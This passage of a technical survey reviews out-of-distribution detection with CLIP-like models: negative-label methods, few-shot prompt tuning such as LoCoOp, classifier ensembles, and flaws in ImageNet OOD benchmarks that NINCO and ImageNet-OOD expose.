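A more direct way to reject an image would be to compare it with "a photo with no dog", but ordinary CLIP handles negation poorly. The training data is a likely reason. Web captions mostly name what a picture shows, so a caption containing the word "dog" usually belongs to a picture with a dog. The contrastive loss only requires the encoder to distinguish a caption from the others in its batch, and the word "dog" is usually enough for that. If the embeddings of "a photo with no dog" and "a photo of a dog" are close together, both have nearly the same cosine similarity with any image, and comparing the two scores gives little evidence of whether a dog is present.

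CLIPN, a 2023 method, uses additional data to train a second text encoder for prompts that negate a label. Its detector then compares how well an image matches the ordinary text for a label with how well it matches the "no" text. The negative evidence is specific to each known label, and the user does not need a dictionary to supply negative labels.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, CLIPN had an average AUROC of 93.1% and an FPR95 of 31.1%, better than MCM but worse than NegLabel. With the smaller ViT-B/32, its FPR95 rose to 40.1%, while NegLabel's was 27.9%. The order is less clear on the harder images of NINCO, where Ansari and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 66.5% for CLIPN and 68.7% for NegLabel. But CLIPN's result varied by almost two points between training runs.

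### Adapting to test images and mining the known labels

NegLabel fixes its list of negative labels before testing. AdaNeg, from 2024, changes the labels' representations during testing as unfamiliar images come in, so it needs a stream of test images, as does Hu and colleagues' method of adjusting class embeddings. With the ViT-B/16, AdaNeg reached an FPR95 of 0.7% on iNaturalist and 21.4% on textures, where its rate was half of NegLabel's.

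Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, drop the assumption that the user has the names of the known classes. Their method needs unlabeled images from those classes instead:

1. Group the images into clusters by their CLIP image embeddings. For ImageNet, the researchers used 4,000 clusters, far more than the number of classes.
2. Find the best-matching word in WordNet for every image.
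3. Name each cluster after the word that the most images in it share. Several clusters may get the same name.
4. Use these names as the known labels and all other words in the dictionary as negative labels.

The vote in step 3 removes words that match only a few stray images. The method found about 76% of the ImageNet class names.

One test of the method used a much larger CLIP model, a ViT-H trained on the filtered DFN collection, and six OOD collections chosen for their small overlap with ImageNet. MCM had an AUROC of 92.5% and an FPR95 of 35.2%. The table shows the results for different known and negative labels.

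| Known labels | Negative labels | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's names | 10,000 farthest words | 89.3% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet's names | 40,000 farthest words | 92.3% | 35.3% |
| ImageNet's names | All other words | 93.1% | 32.0% |
| About 1,000 mined names | All other words | 93.8% | 30.7% |
| About 1,500 mined names | All other words | 94.6% | 25.3% |

In the first row, NegLabel uses its standard number of words and performs worse than MCM. Much of ClusterMine's lead over NegLabel comes from keeping more negative labels. When the lists of known labels are equally long, mined names beat the official ones by less than a point of AUROC. The mined names also benefited from ImageNet's training images, which NegLabel never uses.

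The choice of OOD images alone does not explain NegLabel's poor result. Ansari's team and Adaloglou's team both measured AUROC on the following three collections, and NegLabel beats MCM on all three with the smaller model.

| OOD images | MCM, ViT-B/16 | NegLabel, ViT-B/16 | MCM, ViT-H | NegLabel, ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 74.3% | 77.3% | 88.8% | 88.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 92.0% | 93.7% | 96.6% | 94.6% |
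| iNaturalist | 94.6% | 99.5% | 96.6% | 99.4% |

The larger model greatly improves MCM, which leaves less room for the negative labels to help. The logit scale may also contribute, since Adaloglou and colleagues set it to ten times its pretraining value. They also found no benefit from grouping. A user with a new model should therefore retest the number of negative labels, which is awkward because this requires some OOD images.

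ClusterMine's performance also depends on the model. With a ViT-B, its FPR95 on textures was 67.7%, more than three times AdaNeg's. However, it did better than AdaNeg on unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones.

### Changes in the images and in the wording

Negative labels make detection much less sensitive to the style of the familiar images. Jiang and colleagues replaced the ordinary ImageNet photos with other pictures of the same classes and kept the same four out-of-distribution collections.

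| Familiar images | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 43.9% | 25.4% |
| Newly collected photos (ImageNetV2) | 55.6% | 29.8% |
| Sketches | 70.1% | 27.4% |
| Art, toys and other renditions | 76.7% | 20.6% |
| Photos that fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 80.9% | 43.2% |

MCM depends on one label scoring well above the rest, which happens less often when a sketch is hard for the model to classify. NegLabel adds up the scores of all the known labels, so confusion among them has little effect. In one ImageNet photo, a husky wears a shark costume. CLIP labeled it "great white shark" and also divided some of the score between two breeds of sled dog, but all three are known labels, so the total stayed high.

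FPR95 uses a separate threshold for each row, so the table does not show how many sketches a threshold chosen on photos would wrongly reject.

Noise and blur hurt detection more than changes in style do. On ImageNet-C, which adds such distortions to ImageNet photos, Adaloglou and colleagues found that FPR95 rose from 35.3% to 54.9% for NegLabel with 40,000 words and from 25.3% to 49.2% for ClusterMine.

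The wording of the template matters as well, because it affects both the choice of negative labels and the score. With the same ViT-B/16 and ImageNet photos, Jiang's team obtained these averages for NegLabel:

| Template | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| "The nice {label}." | 94.2% | 25.4% |
| "{label}." | 93.7% | 28.3% |
| "A good photo of a {label}." | 92.3% | 32.7% |
| "A photo of a {label}." | 91.3% | 36.8% |
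| "A blurry photo of a {label}." | 88.7% | 46.6% |
| "A dark photo of a {label}." | 86.5% | 54.0% |

With the plain template "A photo of a {label}.", NegLabel's AUROC is only half a point above MCM's, though its FPR95 is still seven points lower. The best template was selected on the same four OOD datasets used for the main results, so those results probably overstate performance on new images. Much of the difference between templates comes from Textures, where FPR95 was 72.1% with the plain template and 43.6% with "The nice {label}."

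## Few-shot prompt learning for detection

A user with a few labeled images of each known class can train the prompt instead of writing it by hand. CoOp does this to improve classification, and several later methods adapt it to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images, typically using 1 to 16 labeled images per class.

The photos help by showing what the in-distribution (ID) classes look like in the user's own images, but they don't show what else might turn up. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that no training set can cover everything a system may encounter, and that detectors trained on outliers are sensitive to the choice of outliers. Few-shot methods therefore usually use the ID photos to make substitutes for out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

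### Background patches

CoOp trains each label's text embedding to match whole photos, backgrounds included. If most of the dog photos show grass, the embedding of "dog" may move toward grass, and a cow in a meadow may then score too high. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, counter this by training on the background as well:

1. Embed the whole photo and each of its 196 patches.
2. Compute the label probabilities for every patch.
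3. Select the patches for which the photo's correct label is not among the top K labels. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, K is 200.
4. Adjust the prompt so that the whole photo gets its correct label and the selected patches get nearly equal probabilities for all labels.

With $p_y$ for the correct label's probability on the whole photo and $q_{jk}$ for the probability of label k on a selected patch j, the two loss terms are

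$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}} = -\log p_y, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}} = \sum_k q_{jk}\log q_{jk}$$

The second term is the negative of the patch's entropy. Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}} + 0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}$, so it raises the entropy of background patches, whereas test-time prompt tuning lowers the entropy of whole images.

Suppose that the list has five labels and K is 1, the same proportion as 200 in 1,000. A patch of grass in a dog photo might have these made-up cosines:

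| Label | Cosine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| lawn mower | 0.24 | 69.3% |
| hay | 0.23 | 25.5% |
| dog | 0.21 | 3.5% |
| wolf | 0.20 | 1.3% |
| cat | 0.19 | 0.5% |

The correct label, "dog", ranks third, so the method selects the patch. The entropy of the patch's class probabilities is 0.80, and equal probabilities would raise it to log 5, or 1.61. The training step lowers the logit for "lawn mower" and raises the other four, including the one for "dog".

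The entropy term depends only on the differences between cosines, so it does not quite achieve the goal Miyai and colleagues describe, which is to make background patches dissimilar to every label. A patch whose cosine is 0.30 with all five labels satisfies the term as well as one whose cosine is 0.10 with all five. The term is still good enough for MCM, which also depends only on these differences.

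The choice of K matters little unless it is extreme. With K = 0, the method treats every patch as background, including those that show the dog, and detection gets worse. Performance stayed high from K = 200 to K = 980, even though the method selects only about one patch per photo at K = 980.

The next table gives results for ViT-B/16 with the full ImageNet list and the usual four OOD datasets. The GL-MCM score adds the best-matching patch to MCM.

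| Prompt | Images per class | Score | AUROC | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0 | MCM | 90.8% | 42.8% | 67.0% |
| Hand-written | 0 | GL-MCM | 90.8% | 35.5% | 67.0% |
| CoOp | 1 | MCM | 90.0% | 44.8% | 66.2% |
| LoCoOp | 1 | MCM | 91.5% | 40.2% | 66.9% |
| LoCoOp | 1 | GL-MCM | 92.1% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| CoOp | 16 | MCM | 91.9% | 36.8% | 72.1% |
| CoOp | 16 | GL-MCM | 91.8% | 30.7% | 72.1% |
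| LoCoOp | 16 | MCM | 92.7% | 34.0% | 71.7% |
| LoCoOp | 16 | GL-MCM | 93.5% | 28.7% | 71.7% |

With 16 images per class, LoCoOp's best FPR95 is 14 points lower than plain MCM's, but about half of that reduction comes from GL-MCM, which needs no training. Ordinary CoOp accounts for most of the rest, and LoCoOp's background term lowers FPR95 by another two points. The background term matters more with one image per class, because CoOp alone then makes detection slightly worse than it is without tuning.

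LoCoOp's accuracy with 16 images is 0.4 points below CoOp's. Miyai and colleagues suggest that backgrounds sometimes help classification, since grass makes "dog" more likely, and that LoCoOp loses some of this benefit.

The averages hide a difference between the OOD collections. This table gives the FPR95 with GL-MCM:

| OOD images | No tuning | LoCoOp, 1 image | LoCoOp, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|
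| iNaturalist (plants) | 15.2% | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 30.4% | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Places (scenes) | 38.9% | 34.0% | 32.9% |
| Textures | 57.9% | 49.9% | 42.3% |

Tuning improved detection of scenes and textures but not of plants. The background term explains this only in part, because one-image CoOp also raised the FPR95 on plants, to 21.3%. A user who mostly expects unfamiliar objects may therefore gain less from tuning than the average result suggests.

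LoCoOp is no longer close to the best result on this benchmark. Voyager, the 2026 method that learns which encoder layers to use, reached an FPR95 of 18.9%. Like LoCoOp, it trains on a few photos per class, but it also uses images from the web.

### Outliers cropped from familiar photos

*ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2023) makes outliers from crops instead of patches. The method takes 256 random crops of each photo and compares them with "a photo of a {label}" for the correct label. The 32 most similar crops serve as ID examples and the 32 least similar as outliers. A crop with a paw and some grass partly resembles a dog photo without clearly showing a dog, which makes it a useful stand-in for difficult OOD images.

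The method then learns one prompt for each known label and 100 OOD prompts that contain no class name. A penalty on the similarity between OOD prompts keeps them from all converging on the same kind of outlier. The score is the known labels' share of the softmax probability, as with negative labels from a dictionary, but here the negatives are learned. Ideally, one OOD prompt becomes a "dog-like" prompt that matches images of wolves better than the "dog" prompt does.

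The number of outliers is fixed, so a close-up in which the dog fills the frame also yields 32 of them, and some may plainly show a dog. This may explain an otherwise puzzling result. Let q be the share of the softmax that goes to the OOD prompts for a cropped outlier. Bai and colleagues tried two losses that both push q toward 1:

$$-\log q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log(1-q)$$

The second loss worked better. The slope with respect to the log-odds between the two groups of prompts has size 1 − q for the first loss and q for the second. For a crop that still looks like a dog, with q = 5%, the slopes are 0.95 and 0.05. Such crops therefore have little effect on training under the second loss, which makes wrongly chosen outliers less harmful.

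Bai and colleagues report an average AUROC of 94.4% and an FPR95 of 26.1% with four images per class and ImageNet as the ID set. They tested SUN separately, so the average appears to cover only iNaturalist, Places and Textures. On these three datasets, the figures from Miyai and colleagues average 90.2% AUROC and 44.5% FPR95 for MCM, and 92.3% and 31.9% for LoCoOp with GL-MCM, trained on four images per class. The lead over LoCoOp is plausible, but its size is uncertain because Bai and colleagues elsewhere give their own four-image AUROC as 96.7%. They also report a lower FPR95, 24.1%, with only one image per class.

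### Separate prompts for parts of an image

LoCoOp uses the same text embeddings for whole images and for patches. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Local-Prompt* that matching text to whole images and matching it to patches are different tasks. A cat and a tiger look similar overall, so a detector may need to compare details such as forehead markings to tell them apart.

The method keeps "a photo of a {label}" for the whole image and learns a second set of prompts for patches, one for each label plus a few negative prompts. It also takes random crops and uses those most similar to the correct label as positive examples and the least similar as outliers. Training strengthens the match between a positive crop's best patches and the correct label's patch prompt, and between an outlier and the negative prompts.

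The detection score adds the average of the k best patch matches to MCM, whereas GL-MCM adds only the best match. Averaging reduces the effect of a single accidental match.

Zeng and colleagues report that their detector, trained on four ImageNet images per class, had 5.2 points lower FPR95 and one point higher ID accuracy than the best earlier few-shot method. It also did better than earlier methods trained on 16 images per class. Because the whole-image prompt stays fixed during training, a user can later replace it with a learned one, such as LoCoOp's.

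### Learned negative prompts

Another approach is to learn the equivalent of "a photo with no dog." NegPrompt, from *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), learns negative templates that work with any class name. It trains them only on ID images. It can also train them on a small part of the label list and then insert the names of the remaining classes. If the templates capture negation, a user could add a class without collecting photos of it.

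*Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) combines two kinds of negative prompt. One kind contains fixed labels that people supply, and the other uses learned vectors for the label too. Training pulls the ordinary prompts toward the ID images and pushes the negative prompts away from them.

Training negative prompts to be far from ID images can leave them far from OOD images too. An embedding far from every image would satisfy this training goal but detect nothing. In NegLabel, the dictionary words farthest from the known labels had the same problem. Fixed labels help because they tie some negative prompts to things that exist. Cropped outliers also help, because they give the negative prompts images to match.

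### Does tuning help or harm detection?

Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, tested methods designed only for classification, using 16 images per class and five ID datasets. Besides CoOp and CoCoOp, they tried Tip-Adapter, which stores the embeddings of the labeled images. It scores each class by adding a new image's similarity to that class's stored embeddings and its cosine similarity to the label. The basic version needs no training, and a second version tunes the stored embeddings.

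The table shows the results with the object photos of Caltech101 as the ID set, averaged over the usual four OOD collections.

| Method | ID accuracy | FPR95, largest cosine | FPR95, MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labeled images | 92.9% | 38.0% | 15.3% |
| Tip-Adapter, no training | 95.0% | 13.9% | 6.2% |
| Tip-Adapter, tuned | 95.7% | 14.8% | 6.1% |
| CoOp | 95.3% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| CoCoOp | 95.0% | 5.9% | 5.0% |

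All four methods helped. With MCM, storing the photos worked about as well as training on them, so most of the benefit came from having the photos. Ming and Li found that CoOp and CoCoOp moved ID images a few degrees closer to their nearest label and OOD images slightly further away.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On ImageNet, CoOp with MCM had an FPR95 of 37.7%, about five points below the untuned model's. For car models and pet breeds, detection was nearly perfect before tuning.

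The choice of score can matter more than the tuning. For a CoOp-tuned ViT-B/32 on Caltech101, the FPR95 was 6.2% with MCM but 26.4% with the largest softmax probability at CLIP's usual logit scale. Someone who tunes a prompt for classification and then thresholds this softmax probability could wrongly conclude that tuning had harmed detection.

Better classification does not guarantee better detection either. In Miyai and colleagues' comparison, classifiers trained on all of ImageNet were about 80% accurate, but three detectors built on them had FPR95s between 42% and 50%, similar to or worse than that of untuned CLIP with GL-MCM.

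### Combining classifiers instead of tuning a prompt

*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) leaves the prompt unchanged and averages the probabilities of three classifiers: an ordinary network trained on the ID images, zero-shot CLIP, and a linear probe, which is a single trained layer on top of CLIP's image embeddings. The OOD score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and a high entropy marks the image as unfamiliar. Averaging the probabilities before computing the entropy makes the score reflect disagreement between the classifiers. Suppose that, with two labels, one classifier gives "dog" 95% and another gives "wolf" 95%. Each has an entropy of 0.20, so averaging their entropies would suggest a familiar image. Averaging the probabilities first gives 50% for each label and an entropy of 0.69.

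The next table gives the AUROC for far-OOD images, whose classes are very different from the listed ones. All the detectors use CLIP's ViT-B/16, and COOkeD adds a ResNet-50.

| Detector | ImageNet | Satellite images | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 91.3% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| GL-MCM | 92.0% | 91.3% | 87.0% |
| NegLabel | 94.7% | 98.5% | 90.7% |
| COOkeD | 93.5% | 99.3% | 97.9% |

NegLabel, which uses no training images, detects these images better than COOkeD on ImageNet. COOkeD's advantage there is classification accuracy, which was 77% with a smaller ResNet-18, compared with 67% for zero-shot CLIP. On textures, where zero-shot CLIP is only 56% accurate, COOkeD reached 85% and also had a clear lead in detection.

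COOkeD is not a few-shot method, since its trained parts use the full training sets, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did not test it against a prompt-tuned detector. It suits users who already have a trained classifier and the compute to run CLIP alongside it. LoCoOp is still an option for users with only a few photos.

### When the images change after tuning

The LoCoOp experiments and those of Ming and Li use the same ID classes for tuning and evaluation. Detection may be less reliable on new classes, because the calibration results show that CoOp became overconfident and less accurate on classes left out of tuning. A detector that worked on one label list should therefore be retested when the list changes.

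Images can also change in appearance while their classes stay the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues mixed the ImageNet test photos with distorted images, images in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photos. The labels still applied, so a good detector should accept these images. The table gives the AUROC against iNaturalist, using the largest probability as the score.

| Classifier | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
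|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 48.8% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Linear probe | 74.6% | 61.9% | 89.1% | 74.9% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 67.0% | 59.2% | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| COOkeD | 77.3% | 64.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% |

The linear probe was slightly better than zero-shot CLIP at first but seven points worse afterwards. Training on one kind of image thus made detection more fragile, and including zero-shot CLIP in the average reduced the drop. Prompt tuning changes far less of the model than training a classifier does, so it may be affected less.

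*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) compares prompt tuning with MCM on photos from successive time periods. With CLEAR100 as the ID set and COCO as the OOD set, FPR95 rose from 31.1% in an early period to 39.3% in a late one for MCM, and from 24.8% to 30.8% for LoCoOp. At face value, LoCoOp stayed ahead of MCM and worsened less. But on all five OOD datasets, MCM worsened by exactly 8.2 points and LoCoOp by exactly 6.0. Separate measurements would normally vary, so these figures are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

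T-QPM's figure rose only from 17.4% to 20.5%. The method keeps CLIP frozen, recomputes what typical ID images look like in each period, and retrains two weights that combine its scores. It needs labeled photos from every period and a caption for each test image.

T-QPM's use of captions is hard to justify. It lowers an image's score when the caption resembles a known label, on the grounds that an OOD image may have a misleadingly familiar caption. But an ordinary dog photo with an accurate caption also resembles "dog", so T-QPM lowers its score too.

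Sekeh and Wisell (October 2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, ask when detection can work as a model moves from one environment to another. They analyze the largest cosine. Let γ be its average for ID images minus its average for OOD images, and let ν be the sum of its variances in the two groups. If γ is positive, then

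$$\text{AUROC} \geq \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + \nu}$$

For a gap of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03 in each group, the bound guarantees an AUROC of only 58%. If the scores followed normal distributions, the AUROC would be about 88%. The bound is loose because it holds for any distribution with these averages and variances.

Leaving old labels on the list can also make a detector accept unfamiliar images. Suppose a camera moves from a farm to a harbor, and only harbor objects now count as familiar. If "cow" stays on the list, a cow photo still matches it and is accepted. Adding labels never lowers an image's largest cosine similarity, so at a fixed threshold, keeping the farm labels can't reduce the number of farm photos accepted. This proof does not apply to the softmax version of MCM, because each extra label also enlarges the denominator.

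Sekeh and Wisell propose keeping the old labels in a separate term, which raises the score if the two environments are similar and lowers it if they are not. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a detector using this score accepts no more OOD images than MCM does at an adjusted threshold. The theorem does not cover how many ID images each detector accepts at those thresholds, so it does not establish that the new score separates ID from OOD images better. The paper contains no experiments, and its assumptions remain untested.

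## Similar unknown classes and flawed benchmarks

Most of the FPR95 figures in the last three sections come from one test, which uses ImageNet's 1,000 labels as the list and four other image collections as OOD. Few classes in those collections resemble a listed one, so the test barely measures performance on harder cases. Many of the images treated as OOD also show something on the list.

### The common ImageNet test

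The iNaturalist collection has 10,000 photos of 110 plant species. SUN and Places contain scenes, such as hayfields and lagoons. Textures has 5,640 images sorted by pattern, such as "striped". Miyai and colleagues note that these classes are far from ImageNet's in meaning, which may make the two groups easy to tell apart. They recommend harder tests, such as the ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 sets of Ming and colleagues, which divide ImageNet's own classes into listed and unlisted ones.

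Researchers call OOD images near-OOD when their true class is similar to a listed class, but they apply the term inconsistently. Li and colleagues classify iNaturalist as near-OOD, while it is far-OOD in OpenOOD, a widely used suite of tests. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same image collections.

### Why similar classes get through

The viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch but has a black line across its hindwings. ImageNet has a class for the monarch but not for the viceroy. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested more than 500 models, and every one labeled over half of the viceroy photos as monarchs.

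Suppose that the list is "monarch butterfly", "bee" and "daisy". With made-up cosines, the scores might look like this:

| Photo | Cosines | MCM (scale 1) | Confidence (scale 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | 0.31, 0.20, 0.19 | 35.9% | over 99.9% |
| Viceroy | 0.30, 0.20, 0.19 | 35.7% | over 99.9% |
| Truck | 0.20, 0.18, 0.17 | 33.9% | 84.4% |

A threshold of 35% rejects the truck but accepts the viceroy. A threshold high enough to reject the viceroy would also reject many slightly blurred monarchs. A better logit scale doesn't help, because the viceroy does match one label much better than the others.

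Galil and colleagues suspect that the wording of class names makes the problem worse for CLIP. "Monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" share a word, so their text embeddings are probably close together, and any butterfly may match "monarch butterfly" fairly well. An ordinary classifier doesn't use the names, so it confuses only butterflies that look alike.

Close text embeddings do not make two classes inseparable, however. If the embeddings have a cosine of c with each other, an image's cosines with them can differ by at most

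$$\lVert \mathbf{t}_1 - \mathbf{t}_2 \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

which is 0.32 for c = 0.95. A lead of only 0.02 is worth odds of about 7 to 1 at a logit scale of 100. If "viceroy butterfly" were on the list and led by that much, the monarch label would get only 12% of the probability that the two share. The trouble is that the user would have to know which names to add.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared several detectors on near-OOD and far-OOD images, using all 1,000 ImageNet labels as the label list. The near-OOD images come from NINCO and SSB-hard, and the far-OOD images from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Among the detectors, TAG averages its score over several altered versions of the prompts, and COOkeD combines CLIP with classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

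| Detector | Near, ViT-B/16 | Far, ViT-B/16 | Near, ViT-L/14 | Far, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 68.9% | 91.3% | 73.3% | 91.5% |
| GL-MCM | 71.0% | 92.0% | 73.9% | 90.9% |
| TAG | 69.9% | 87.6% | 75.7% | 90.7% |
| NegLabel | 73.2% | 94.7% | 77.9% | 94.8% |
| COOkeD | 76.3% | 93.5% | 81.7% | 95.2% |

Every detector loses 13 to 23 points on the near-OOD images. The larger CLIP model helps more with these than with far-OOD images. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with its softmax confidence as the score, reached 76.0% on near-OOD images and 85.2% on far-OOD images. Zero-shot CLIP with MCM beats it on far-OOD images but does worse on near-OOD ones.

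How near an OOD image is to the known classes depends on the label list. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used only 200 of the ImageNet labels and kept the same OOD images, MCM's near-OOD AUROC with ViT-B/16 rose from 68.9% to 84.6%, probably partly because the shorter list lacks most of the classes these images resemble.

### CLIP's shrinking advantage

Galil and colleagues graded OOD classes by difficulty. They took the ImageNet-21k classes that are not among the 1,000 listed ones and removed obvious overlaps. For each model they then did the following:

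1. Average the model's confidence over 150 images of each unlisted class.
2. Sort the classes by this average.
3. Form 11 groups of 1,000 classes, from level 0, with the lowest confidence, to level 10, with the highest.
4. Measure the AUROC of each group on 50 other images per class.

For CLIP, the confidence score was the largest cosine similarity. The best CLIP model had a higher average AUROC over the 11 levels than 96% of the other models. Its lead shrank as the classes got harder, and at level 10 it fell below the median. Among three ResNet-50s with different training, the CLIP-trained one led up to level 6 and then fell behind.

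Each model has its own levels, so CLIP's level 10, the hardest, contains different classes from another model's. Results at this level are still comparable. If a model does better on its own hardest classes than CLIP does on CLIP's, it should also do better than CLIP on CLIP's hardest classes, because those can't be harder for it than its own.

A later audit weakens this evidence because it found that 38% of a sample of the benchmark's images showed something from an ImageNet class. Such images tend to get high confidence, so classes with many of them are probably concentrated in the hardest levels. Some of CLIP's apparent errors at level 10 may therefore be correct answers.

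### OOD images that show listed objects

For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD collections. They found two kinds of overlap with ImageNet. Some OOD classes are also ImageNet classes under another name, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, an object from an ImageNet class happens to be in the picture, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

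A simple formula shows the effect. Let c be the share of "OOD" images that show a listed object, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and f the share of truly OOD images that it accepts. Then

$$\text{measured FPR95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

A perfect detector accepts no truly OOD image, so f = 0. Its threshold accepts 95% of the images that show listed objects, so a = 0.95. If c is 20%, its measured FPR95 is 19% instead of 0%. Its AUROC is 90% instead of 100%, because the images that show listed objects score no lower, on average, than the ID images.

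The table applies this to some of the audited collections.

| Collection | Images with a listed object | FPR95 of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 70.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 98.8% |

These results contradict Li and colleagues, who say the four collections in the common test were rigorously filtered so that nothing overlaps with the list. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not audit SUN.

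Published detectors already score better than a perfect detector would. On Places, NegLabel has an FPR95 of 35.6% and MCM has an AUROC of about 90%. To get such scores, they must reject many images that do show listed objects. Even if SUN had no overlap, a perfect detector would average an FPR95 of about 21% on the four collections. Voyager and MM-Log, the best detectors in the earlier comparison, average 18.9% and 18.5%. Detectors that lower this average further may therefore be worse at the stated task.

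This conclusion depends on a strict definition that counts an image as in-distribution if any listed object is visible in it. Someone who only cares about a photo's main subject might want the detector to reject a desert road with a small pole beside it, even though "pole" is an ImageNet label. The collections don't specify whether they test for any listed object or only for the main subject.

The strict definition also penalizes better models. In one example, a strong image-only classifier recognized that pole and accepted the image, which counted as an error, while a weaker classifier missed the pole and rejected the image, which counted as correct.

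Overlap can't explain the whole near-OOD problem. SSB-hard supplies half of the near-OOD results above, and a perfect detector would average about 90% on the two collections, far above MCM's 69%. On NINCO, which has no overlap, Ansari's team measured 74% for MCM.

### NINCO and ImageNet-OOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a replacement. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The researchers checked every image themselves and left out any that showed even part of an object from an ImageNet class. They also dropped classes that an ImageNet label could be read to cover. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet's label for the Bornean species also includes the plain word "orangutan".

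Most of the tested models were image-only classifiers, but two were zero-shot CLIP models. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over the 64 classes.

| Model | Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B, zero-shot | MCM | 79.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L, zero-shot | MCM | 67.1% |
| ResNet-50, image-only | Softmax confidence | 72.4% |
| ResNet-50, image-only | Best of eleven scores | 62.1% |
| ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, image-only | Mahalanobis distance | 27.5% |

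The last model still failed badly on some classes. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it often classified as bagels.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black or white ones, which any detector should reject. Some detectors that did well on photos failed on these sets. For example, one image-only network with the Mahalanobis score accepted every black image. The zero-shot CLIP detectors did well on them, so their weakness is specific to unlisted classes that resemble listed ones.

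Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, see a different problem in NINCO and similar collections. The images in these collections come from different sources than ImageNet's, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in style. Yang and colleagues took 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21k, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet's. They removed classes that were broader or narrower versions of a listed one, then spent 20 hours picking classes that people can tell apart from the listed ones. They excluded "viola", for example, because violas look too much like violins.

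They tested nine scores on 13 image-only convolutional networks but did not test any CLIP model. On OpenImage-O, the best score beat plain softmax confidence by 5.5 points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, the same score was 0.3 points worse than softmax confidence, and none of the others gained a full point. Much of the apparent progress of these scores may therefore come from detecting a change of image source. In support of this, the scores separated blurred or noisy photos from ordinary ones even in networks with random weights, which had not learned any classes. On ImageNet-OOD, the same networks performed at chance.

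ImageNet-OOD leaves out all living things because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the unlisted breeds and species that cause many problems. NINCO takes more than half of its classes from a collection of species, so the two datasets complement each other.

### ImageNet's mislabeled photos

The newest and hardest of these collections comes from ImageNet itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started from a project that relabeled all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos and could not assign a listed class to 2,597 of them. Two annotators examined each of these photos, with a description by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the listed classes that an image-text model ranked closest, and the classes that people often confused with the original label. When they disagreed, a third annotator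 joined them, and all three had to agree.

They found that 655 photos showed an identifiable class outside the list, such as a fish called the Denison barb in a photo labeled "electric ray". Another 962 showed a listed class, and the remaining 980 were ambiguous. The 655 photos cover 522 classes, and just over half show a close relative of the original label.

In the paper's comparison with older collections, the lowest FPR95 on the new photos was 65.0%, from EVA02-L, an image-only classifier. The same model reached 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, using the best score for each. Outside that comparison, DINOv3, another image-only model, did marginally better on the new photos, at 64.4%.

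Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight contrastive image-text models. The table shows the FPR95 for four of them and the average for all eight. "Known labels" is the best of seven scores that use only the listed class names. "Siblings" are about 19,600 negative labels that GPT-5.4 generated when asked for 20 close relatives of each listed class.

| Model | Known labels | WordNet negatives | Siblings | True names |
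|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 73.4% | 33.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 84.0% | 75.3% | 63.3% | 21.5% |
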